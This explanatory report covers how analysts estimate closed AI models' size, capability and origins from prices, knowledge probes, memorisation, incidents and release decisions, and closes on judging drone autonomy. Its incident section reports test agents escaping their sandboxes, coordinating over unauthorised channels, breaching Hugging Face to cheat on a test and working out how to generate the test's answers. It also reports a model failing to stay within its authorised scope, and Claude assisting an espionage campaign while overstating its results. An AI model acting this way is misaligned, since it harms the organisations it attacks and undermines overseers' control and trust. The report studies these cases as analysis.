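Price helps in estimating a model's size because the host can trade it against speed. One read of the parameters can serve a whole batch of customers, so larger batches are cheaper but slower. Epoch AI searches possible set-ups for the lowest cost at each speed. If a model of a given size would cost more to run than the maker charges, that size is probably too large, unless the maker sells at a loss. This gives an upper bound, and the true size could be far lower if the profit margin is high.

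A forum comment, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, assumes that Anthropic's Claude Opus models have 3 trillion parameters and that Anthropic earns an average of $1.20 to $1.90 per million tokens from them. With 650 billion active parameters, a million tokens would cost $0.21 to $0.29 to produce, for a gross margin of 83–84%. With 400 billion, they would cost $0.16 to $0.21, for a margin of 87–89%. An outsider would have to know the margin to within a few percentage points to tell the two designs apart.

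In 2024, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used speed and price to guess the size of closed models. According to The Decoder, it put OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second at the time. Under the square rule, that range alone corresponds to a factor of 2.25 in size.

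Response times can also reveal something about a model's design. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. When Epoch AI timed both families, the delay before GPT-5.6's first token grew faster than linearly with prompt length, while the Claude models behaved very differently. The price difference therefore probably reflects how the models handle long texts, which is separate from their size.

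### One name, many services

Many companies host open-weight models, so analysts can compare the speed and price of services offered under the same model name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured such services in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a platform that routes requests between hosts. Most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular models, but speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varied much more. For DeepSeek-V3.2, sending each request to a suitable host raised average speed by about 90% over the official service. An analyst who applied the square rule to the faster figure would conclude that the same model was 3.6 times smaller.

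Speed also changed over time, as hosts improved their set-ups after a model's launch. Prices had no simple relationship to total or active parameter counts. Several team members disclose that they work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that routing matters. The variation in speed is still plausible, since hosts choose their own chips and batch sizes.

Hosts that offer a model under the same name may not be running the same model. They may compress the parameters to save memory, add safety filters or fine-tune the model, and Li and colleagues avoid claiming that two hosts run identical weights. Assessors can test for differences by statistically comparing many answers from a host with answers from the published weights. In one such study, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed in distribution from those from Meta's own version. An assessor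 who tests an open-weight model through a host may therefore be testing a slightly different model from the published one.

### Counting obscure facts

A model's answers depend much less on the host's chips. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers by testing how many obscure facts it knows. A model has to store a fact like the founding year of a small museum because it can't work it out the way it can a sum. Earlier experiments suggest that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so knowing more facts requires more parameters.

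The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest tier asks what the Bolshaya Khopa, in northern Russia, flows into. A language model wrote most of the easy questions, but this did not work for the hard ones because a model can only write questions about facts it knows. Li took the hard questions from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists' publications.

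Li sorts the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models, which range from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that every landmark gets wrong. Li discards a question if a smaller landmark answers it correctly and a larger one doesn't, since that usually means the question is ambiguous.

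Each model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. Li then fits a straight line to 93 open-weight models of known size. In the revised version of the paper it is

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

where $A$ is the accuracy and $N$ the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Inverting the line gives the size of a closed model:

$$\hat{N} = 10^{(A - 0.242)/0.159}$$

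GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

Li checked the method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the others. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, 72% within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. Some were much worse. The method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

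For mixture-of-experts models, accuracy tracked total parameters more closely than active parameters (67% of the variation explained, compared with 41%). This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. The resulting estimate of total parameters can't be used directly in the formula for training compute, which uses active parameters.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper, in April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on social media. Lawrence Chan and Ben Sturgeon reproduced the work from Li's published code and data. After correcting two faults, they estimated about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

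Most of the change came from the scoring. The first version scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a refusal as 0, so a small model that guesses at everything can score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code raised them to zero. Suppose a small model scores 0.9, 0.3, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, −0.9 and −0.9 on the seven tiers. Its average is −0.34, or 0.17 if the negative scores count as zero.

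The floor raised the scores of weak models but hardly affected the strongest, which rarely scored below zero. This made the line flatter, so high scores corresponded to larger estimated sizes. With the floor, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised the estimated size by about 17%, compared with 9% after the corrections. In Li's own recalculation, removing the floor alone cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

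Chan and Sturgeon also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, mostly because several people had the same name. One question asked when the Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party was founded, which some sources date to 1920 and others to 1921. Removing the flagged questions accounts for the rest of the fall, from 1.9 to about 1.5 trillion.

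Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper with coding agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. It also removes 89 faulty questions, a change that Li says moved the leading estimates by less than 5%.

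| Version | Wrong answers | Floor at zero | GPT-5.5, trillions | 90% interval, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Cost a point | Yes | 9.7 | 3.2–29 |
| Chan and Sturgeon | Cost a point | No | 1.5 | 0.26–8.3 |
| Revised version | Cost nothing | No effect | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |

Li also applied the critics' scoring to the revised data and got 1.5 trillion again, so the revised figure shouldn't be read as a correction of their estimate. His estimates for GPT-5.5 from the same answers ranged from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion, depending on the penalty and whether he used the floor. A small penalty fits the open-weight models slightly better than none, but it gives 3.0 or 4.1 trillion depending on the floor, so fit does not settle the choice. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves less to adjust, which is a good reason for choosing a convention but does not show that 4.7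 trillion is closer to the truth.

The scoring doesn't explain the whole drop either. With no penalty, the first version's data gave an estimate of 7.6 trillion, and the revised data give 4.7 trillion. Removing faulty questions should have changed the estimate by only a few per cent, so most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps changes in the set of open-weight models used to fit the line.

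The quoted interval, a factor of 3.2 either way, covers only the scatter of models around one line, not the choice of scoring. It may also be too narrow at the top, because the largest open-weight model in the fit has 1.6 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 is well beyond that. Chan and Sturgeon did not present their own figure of 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate. They thought the underlying idea was sound, but took the gap as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices like the scoring.

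Refusals can distort the estimates even more than the scoring does. Without a penalty, a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge. The estimates fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8, but Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. He treats such figures as lower bounds. The estimates also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. Reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose size is public, by 17 percentage points, which corresponds to a twelvefold increase in estimated size on the revised line.

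### Lower bounds from famous books

A second method tests recall of famous texts rather than factual knowledge. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives models short fragments of 37 such texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, and asks for the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in recall should come mostly from size. The fragments are 4 to 24 tokens long. The study uses 100 fragments of each length from each text and words each request five ways. With a few obscure texts added for comparison, this makes 123,000 queries per model.

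Nikolić compresses each model's results into a single score, $z$, chosen to separate the models as widely as possible, and fits a curve to 19 dense open-weight models:

$$\hat{N} = 41.18 \times e^{0.62 z}$$

with $\hat{N}$ in billions. When he left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so he halves the estimate to get a lower bound. He also compares the target text by text with each dense model. If it does significantly better than one of them, he infers that it has at least as many parameters. The final bound is the higher of the two results.

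The bounds held for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models he tried, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, and many were very loose. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its bound was 111 billion. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 has 176 billion, but the curve gave an estimate of 302 billion, so its bound was valid only because the estimate was halved. When the comparison test indicated that one dense model was larger than another, it was wrong about one time in ten.

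Nikolić gives GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 the same bound, 111 billion parameters, and suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models. The evidence for this is weak, because the bound is just the size of Command A, the largest dense model that all three beat. MiMo-V2-Pro got the same bound, though it has nine times that many parameters.

| Model | Li's revised line | Nikolić's lower bound |
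|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 405 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 49 billion |

(The figures for GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 in the middle column come from putting their published accuracies into Li's formula.)

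For GPT-4o the methods agree reasonably well, since Epoch AI's 200 billion lies between the bound and Li's estimate and well within the error of both methods. The figures for Sonnet 4 appear to conflict, since even the top of Li's usual interval, about 157 billion, is far below Nikolić's bound. Refusals are again the likely cause, because Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while few models refuse to complete a line of *Hamlet*. For a model that refuses often, the memorisation bound is probably the better guide, though it could make a model look smaller than it is if the developer had trained the model not to recite books.

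### Shared mistakes

Obscure facts can also give clues to a model's origin. There are many wrong answers to the question of when a particular bridge opened, so two models that both say 1931 when the answer is 1954 may have something in common. Li measures this on the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers:

$$H = \frac{\text{questions with the same wrong answer from both}}{\text{questions that both answer wrongly}}$$

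Refusals do not count toward the score. For pairs of models from different companies, the median score is zero and the mean is 0.02. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably share the same weights, score 0.56. Li treats a score of 0.30 or more as a sign of shared weights, and a score from 0.10 to 0.30 as a sign of a common ancestor or of distillation. A score below 0.10 suggests separate training.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 score 0.89, which is supported by Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made by further training. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 score 0.23, consistent with continued work on one base model. Each pair of successive releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scores below 0.10, which suggests that each release came from a new training run or a heavily changed base.

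Small samples make many of these verdicts fragile. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got the same 33 questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to about three of them, for a score of 0.09. One more matching answer would have moved them into the "common ancestor" group. The comparison between 4.6 and 4.7 rests on only 15 questions. The forum commenter who wrote about Claude's margins disagrees with these verdicts and guesses that Opus 4.8 is built on the same pre-training as the original Opus 4. Samples this small can't rule that out.

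The test might help assess accusations of distillation, but its results are harder to interpret when the models come from different companies. GPT-5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave the same wrong answer on about 7 of 22 questions, and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 on about 8 of 21. Both scores are far above the usual level for unrelated models. But Li compared around 14,000 such pairs, so a few high scores would be likely by chance. He does not think either sample is large enough to rule out an innocent explanation.

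Two models can appear to share a mistake for several reasons. Both may have trained on the same mistaken web page, or on text written by a third model. Llama 3.1 70B appears to be related to a surprising number of models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because many people used it to generate training text. The official answer may also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. The faulty questions were concentrated in the hard tiers, so this could easily affect a sample of 20.

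Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shows the clearest sign of mixed origins, scoring 0.36 to 0.50 against GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen-Max. Li interprets this as heavy training on outputs from several models. The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model was trained on the other's outputs. A low score wouldn't rule out distillation either, because a model trained only on another's mathematical reasoning or code would have picked up few facts about bridges.

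### Size and skill

Even a reliable parameter count would be a poor guide to how well a model reasons. Researchers have described a "densing law", by which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li tested whether factual recall follows this law by fitting accuracy to size and release date for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, recall improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with the 1.29 points expected under the law. Chan and Sturgeon repeated the analysis in several variations on data from the first version of Li's paper. The result held each time, though they point out that the law was never meant to cover factual recall.

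Other benchmarks fall along a range between the two:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | Obscure facts | 91% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions, more reasoning | 69% | 0.82 |
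| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 52% | 1.99 |

The SimpleQA row covers only ten models, so its numbers are rough. On GPQA Diamond, a model of constant size would gain about 24 points in a year. At one doubling every 3.5 months, an analyst who estimated a new model's size from such scores, using a curve fitted a year ago, would get about 11 times its true size.

Inferring reasoning skill from size fails for the same reason. GPT-4.1 knows more of Li's obscure facts than the later GPT-5.4. The "Pro" versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sells for harder problems, score only about one percentage point above the ordinary versions. A government that learned a rival's model had two trillion parameters could estimate the memory needed to run it, but would still have to test whether the model could write a working exploit.

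## What incidents and release decisions reveal about capability

A government may be unable to test whether a rival's model can break into computer networks, but sometimes people use a model to do this, and the victim or the developer reports it. Developers also reveal something about a model's capabilities when they finish it and then restrict access or keep it for themselves. This is more direct evidence of capability than a count of chips or parameters. However, outsiders get it mostly from organisations that choose what to publish and have an interest in how it looks.

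### How much an incident can prove

As in a direct test, a verified success gives a lower bound on capability under the conditions in which it happened, including any human help. If skilled hackers chose the targets, built the tools and corrected the mistakes, the success was a joint result, and an assessor has to subtract what the hackers could have done without the model.

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence $E$ favours a hypothesis $H$:

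$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Let $H$ be the claim that a model can complete a network intrusion without expert help, and suppose an analyst gives it a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst then reads that hackers have used the model in a successful intrusion. Such a report might appear 60% of the time if $H$ is true and 30% of the time if $H$ is false, since good hackers could have succeeded anyway and the report could exaggerate the model's role. The analyst multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is only 2, so the new odds are 1 to 2. If complete logs showed that nobody had helped the model, the second probability might fall to 1% and the ratio would rise to 60.

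| Evidence | Probability if $H$ is true | Probability if $H$ is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance of $H$, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers used the model in an intrusion | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Logs show an intrusion without human help | 60% | 1% | 60 | 94% |
| A year without any report | 97% | 100% | 0.97 | 19.5% |

The last row assumes that, if the model is capable, there is a 30% chance that somebody tries such an attack in a given year, a 50% chance that it succeeds, a 50% chance that investigators notice the AI and a 40% chance that they publish. Together, these give a 3% chance of a published report that year, so a year without one barely changes the estimate. The probabilities are invented, but the absence of a report would remain weak evidence unless all four were high.

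### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. The people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

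Anthropic based these percentages on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. That is too fast for a person typing, so the group had clearly automated the work. The percentages are harder to interpret because the report doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its two detailed examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. But share of time may not reflect importance, since a minute spent deciding which stolen credentials to use could matter more than an hour of scanning.

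The percentages seem to leave out the largest human contribution. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework, the software that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude, and that building it was the hardest part. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also counts at least four points where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back. These checks were necessary because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

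Klein thought that without Claude the operation would have taken a team of about ten people. If he is right, the operation is good evidence that Claude saved labour, but it doesn't show that Claude could do anything a competent team could not.

Outside researchers questioned other parts of Anthropic's report besides the percentages. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences could detect them. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that Chinese state hackers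 would use an American service likely to notice them, and suggested that they had wanted to be seen.

Beaumont also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the tools and computers behind it. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them so that others can check their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with partners. He also held back some of the evidence for Chinese involvement. The evidence he disclosed included similarities to earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, office hours of nine to six and an apparent break on a Chinese holiday. The public report has no prompts, code samples or logs.

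The missing logs matter more than the missing indicators for judging capability. Indicators could help confirm that an intrusion took place and who was behind it, but only a record of each step would show what Claude did by itself. Without that record, the likelihood ratio is probably much closer to 2 than to 60. The general claim is still plausible, since researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop. The evidence supports a lower bound that in September 2025 Claude could do most of the routine work of an intrusion into some real organisations, inside a framework that people had built and with an operator checking the results.

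Second-hand accounts can easily leave out those conditions. The opening paragraph of CyberScoop's article says the group breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number it targeted. If the "handful" of successes was five, the article overstates the number of breaches by a factor of six.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Humans played a far smaller part in an incident the following July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents, meaning that they could use tools and act for long periods without instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out of their isolated test environments, reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood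 Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, of which about 700 joined the attack to look for a way to cheat on the test.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or approved their steps. People provided the test, the computing power and thousands of copies of the models, and Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the internet. The attack succeeded under these conditions, but it is clear what the agents did themselves.

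The evidence is also much better than for GTG-1002. Hugging Face and OpenAI began separate investigations, then found some of the same stolen credentials in their files. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to work from. However, they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. These limits make their account of the agents' motives less certain, but hardly affect the conclusion that the agents broke in.

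It is less clear whether the breach revealed a capability that earlier tests had missed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that it did not. Several benchmarks had already shown that frontier models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several working days. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* agrees that the techniques were familiar, but the security company thinks it was new for agents to choose and combine them without help over a long operation.

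But Epoch AI wrote five weeks before the detailed reports on how the agents had cooperated. A test that scores each agent alone can't measure what hundreds achieve together. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

Large numbers help even without cooperation. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ agents succeeds is

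$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

which is 97% for 700 agents but only 5% for ten. The UK institute's ten runs per task would usually miss an ability this rare. Hugging Face's records suggest that the agents did depend on many attempts. It recovered about 17,600 of their actions, and most belonged to attempts that failed.

The lower bound therefore applies to a large group of agents with generous budgets. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of those budgets were far above what its products allow, so a paying customer might not have been able to repeat the attack. The bound is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other model, an internal prototype that did most of the work in the attack. At least one GPT-5.6 agent reproduced a break-in method, but it may have learned it from other agents' messages.

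The incident also exposed a fault in the test. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI believes that some of them were impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of those that came up in the agents' messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. An analyst who saw only the scores would have counted the failures as a limit on the models' ability. The scores could also have been too high. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the test's answers, but they mostly held back because they expected the scorer to check how they got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built that check.

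A model can have an ability without tending to use it. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions in its commercial products can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure. That is reassuring about ordinary customers, but the models still have the skill. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) also concerns tendency. It recreates the first step of the incident, in which agents that can't finish a task ask for help on a channel nobody assigned to them. Agents did this again in the replication, while in one control condition none of 70 did. Another group tested cooperation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes giving similar agents a research problem, on which they had more success than the group's earlier tools.

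An absence of reported incidents can be weak evidence that none has occurred. OpenAI's agents had used a flaw in an internal system to reach the internet by 26 May, but Hugging Face did not announce its breach until 16 July, so outsiders would have known of no such incident for 51 days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI had. Late in June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July.

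### Why a developer might hold a model back

Capability is only one possible reason for restricting a model. The model may cost too much to serve to the public, or the developer may not trust its behaviour or may want it to seem formidable. If a developer would restrict an exceptionally strong model 80% of the time and an ordinary one 40% of the time, the restriction has a likelihood ratio of 2, which makes it no stronger as evidence than the ambiguous hacking report. An analyst can get stronger evidence by checking what else each explanation predicts.

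| Explanation | What else an analyst should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Capability | Independent tests find a large jump in the restricted skill |
| Cost | Limits on every kind of use, high prices, wider access as more chips arrive |
| Caution | Internal tests find bad behaviour, and access widens as safeguards improve |
| Marketing | Chosen partners make striking claims that outsiders can't check |

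Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic restricted access in 2026, fits both the first row and the last. METR estimated that an early version had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people at least 16 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability also puts Mythos well above the earlier trend. Neither organisation sells the model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos and two other new models, claimed that three weeks of analysis with such models had matched a year of manual testing. It gains from customers' fear of attacks, so its claim deserves less weight. The marketing probably helped both companies, but it does not explain METR's result.

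OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra differently, restricting only its cyber functions. In September 2026 it rated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its own safety framework and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Cost is a poor explanation for the restriction, since an answer about hacking needs roughly as much computing as any other answer of the same length. Either the model's capability or OpenAI's caution could explain it, and OpenAI, which sells the model, assigned the rating.

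OpenAI's decision later that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence about capability. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model can fail in this way without being much more skilled than its predecessor. OpenAI may also have become stricter after dealing with the Hugging Face breach that summer, so a year earlier it might have released the same model.

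A government can also restrict access to a model. According to Recorded Future, the U.S. Commerce Department temporarily applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, and these controls required limiting foreign nationals' access. A foreign analyst who lost access that month learned about American policy, and perhaps about what American officials feared, but gained no direct evidence about the models.

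Some models are not released even to a restricted group of customers. One that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8% in the summer of 2026 on a test of how well a model can replace the company's own researchers. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and the newer Mythos 5 only 50.3%. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several plausible reasons for not releasing Model 2: it could be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors move faster. The scores slightly favour the first reason, because the test measures that kind of work. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are related models and their scores differ by 4.5 points, so Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview is probably real but not enormous.

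### The gap between internal and public models

METR has twice had enough access to compare companies' internal models with public ones. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to an automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that none was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of 19 May. The internal models could therefore still have been two or three months ahead when METR tested them. "Publicly documented" also covers models that a developer has described but lets almost nobody use.

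By autumn Anthropic had more unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and learned of three recent ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says their training ended in July, between August and September, and between September and October. With these models included, the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi attributes the higher figure to the additional internal models, and thinks an analyst with only public models could still have argued that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump at Mythos.

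A rough calculation turns the two rates into a gap. Over one year, progress at 1.9 times the old pace exceeds progress at 1.7 times by

$$(1.9 - 1.7) \times 12 = 2.4\ \text{months}$$

of progress at the old pace, which Anthropic would now cover in five or six weeks. This is a difference between two trend lines. The distance between the best internal model and the best one on sale could be greater, because the one on sale may be several months old. METR's 95% interval for the faster rate also runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 1.7, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

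The acceleration itself is better supported, but METR warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. It also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to employees' reports that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an outsider tracking Anthropic's data centres would have missed the change.

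Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are believable. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report of rapid progress would presumably help the sale.

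Parameter count would not have revealed the capabilities of OpenAI's internal prototype either. The company describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but trained it to be more persistent and to work with other agents.

### Comparing countries when both hold models back

Estimates of the lag between countries usually rely on release dates. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. If American developers wait $h_{US}$ months between finishing a model and releasing it, and Chinese developers wait $h_{CN}$, the lag between the dates on which they finished equally capable models is

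$$\text{lag}_{\text{finished}} = \text{lag}_{\text{released}} + h_{US} - h_{CN}$$

If the published lag is seven months, and American developers delay release by four months and Chinese developers by one, the underlying lag is ten months. If the delays are reversed, it is four months. Nobody outside the companies knows either delay well. By the end of October, Anthropic had kept Model 2 unreleased for at least three months, though a model it released in the meantime may have been just as good. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, as Carlos Perez of TrustedSec pointed out, but no outside organisation seems to have examined them as METR did Anthropic's.

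A change of policy could therefore look like a change in capability. Chinese authorities have reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Recorded Future. If they did, foreign analysts would see fewer strong Chinese models and the published lag would grow, even if Chinese research continued at the same speed. A lag of the same number of months can also represent different amounts of progress. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that two months can contain far more progress when progress is faster.

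The right comparison depends on the decision. Release dates suit someone who wants to know what businesses in each country can buy. A defence ministry needs to include restricted and internal models, because a government may have access to them. Someone worried about criminals would look at open-weight models. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI finds that these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag would rise to six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than a closed one to count as having caught up. That two-month difference is about as long as the plausible delays before release. The analysis leaves out models without enough public benchmark results, including most of those that developers keep to themselves.

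Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in hacking ability, of six to seven months. It also describes a test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. This result sets a lower bound on a Chinese model's hacking ability, and other researchers can check it.

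## Judging the autonomy of weapons already in use

When assessors disagree about a weapon already in use, the dispute is usually over its autonomy, or how much it decides for itself. A successful drone strike, like a successful network intrusion, shows what a machine and its operators can do together but not how they divided the work. A pilot with a good radio link can cause the same damage as a program that picks its own targets, so assessors have to look for other signs of who or what was in control.

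### Four levels of autonomy

Most claims about drones come down to one of four arrangements:

| Level | What a person decides | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The target and every turn | How to stay stable in the air |
| Preset coordinates | A point on the map | How to reach that point |
| Terminal guidance | The target, usually marked on a screen | How to steer during the last part of the flight |
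| Target selection | The area and the kinds of target | Which object to attack |

Journalists may describe a drone at any of the last three levels as autonomous. Many drones can also operate at more than one level, and some change level mid-flight, so knowing a drone's model is not enough to determine how much the drone decided on its own in a particular attack.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

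Wreckage is most useful for ruling out remote control. If investigators find no radio receiver, modem or fibre-optic cable, nobody was steering the drone when it hit. The other three levels remain possible. A camera and a fast processor suggest that the drone did more than fly to preset coordinates, but they may have been used only for navigation.

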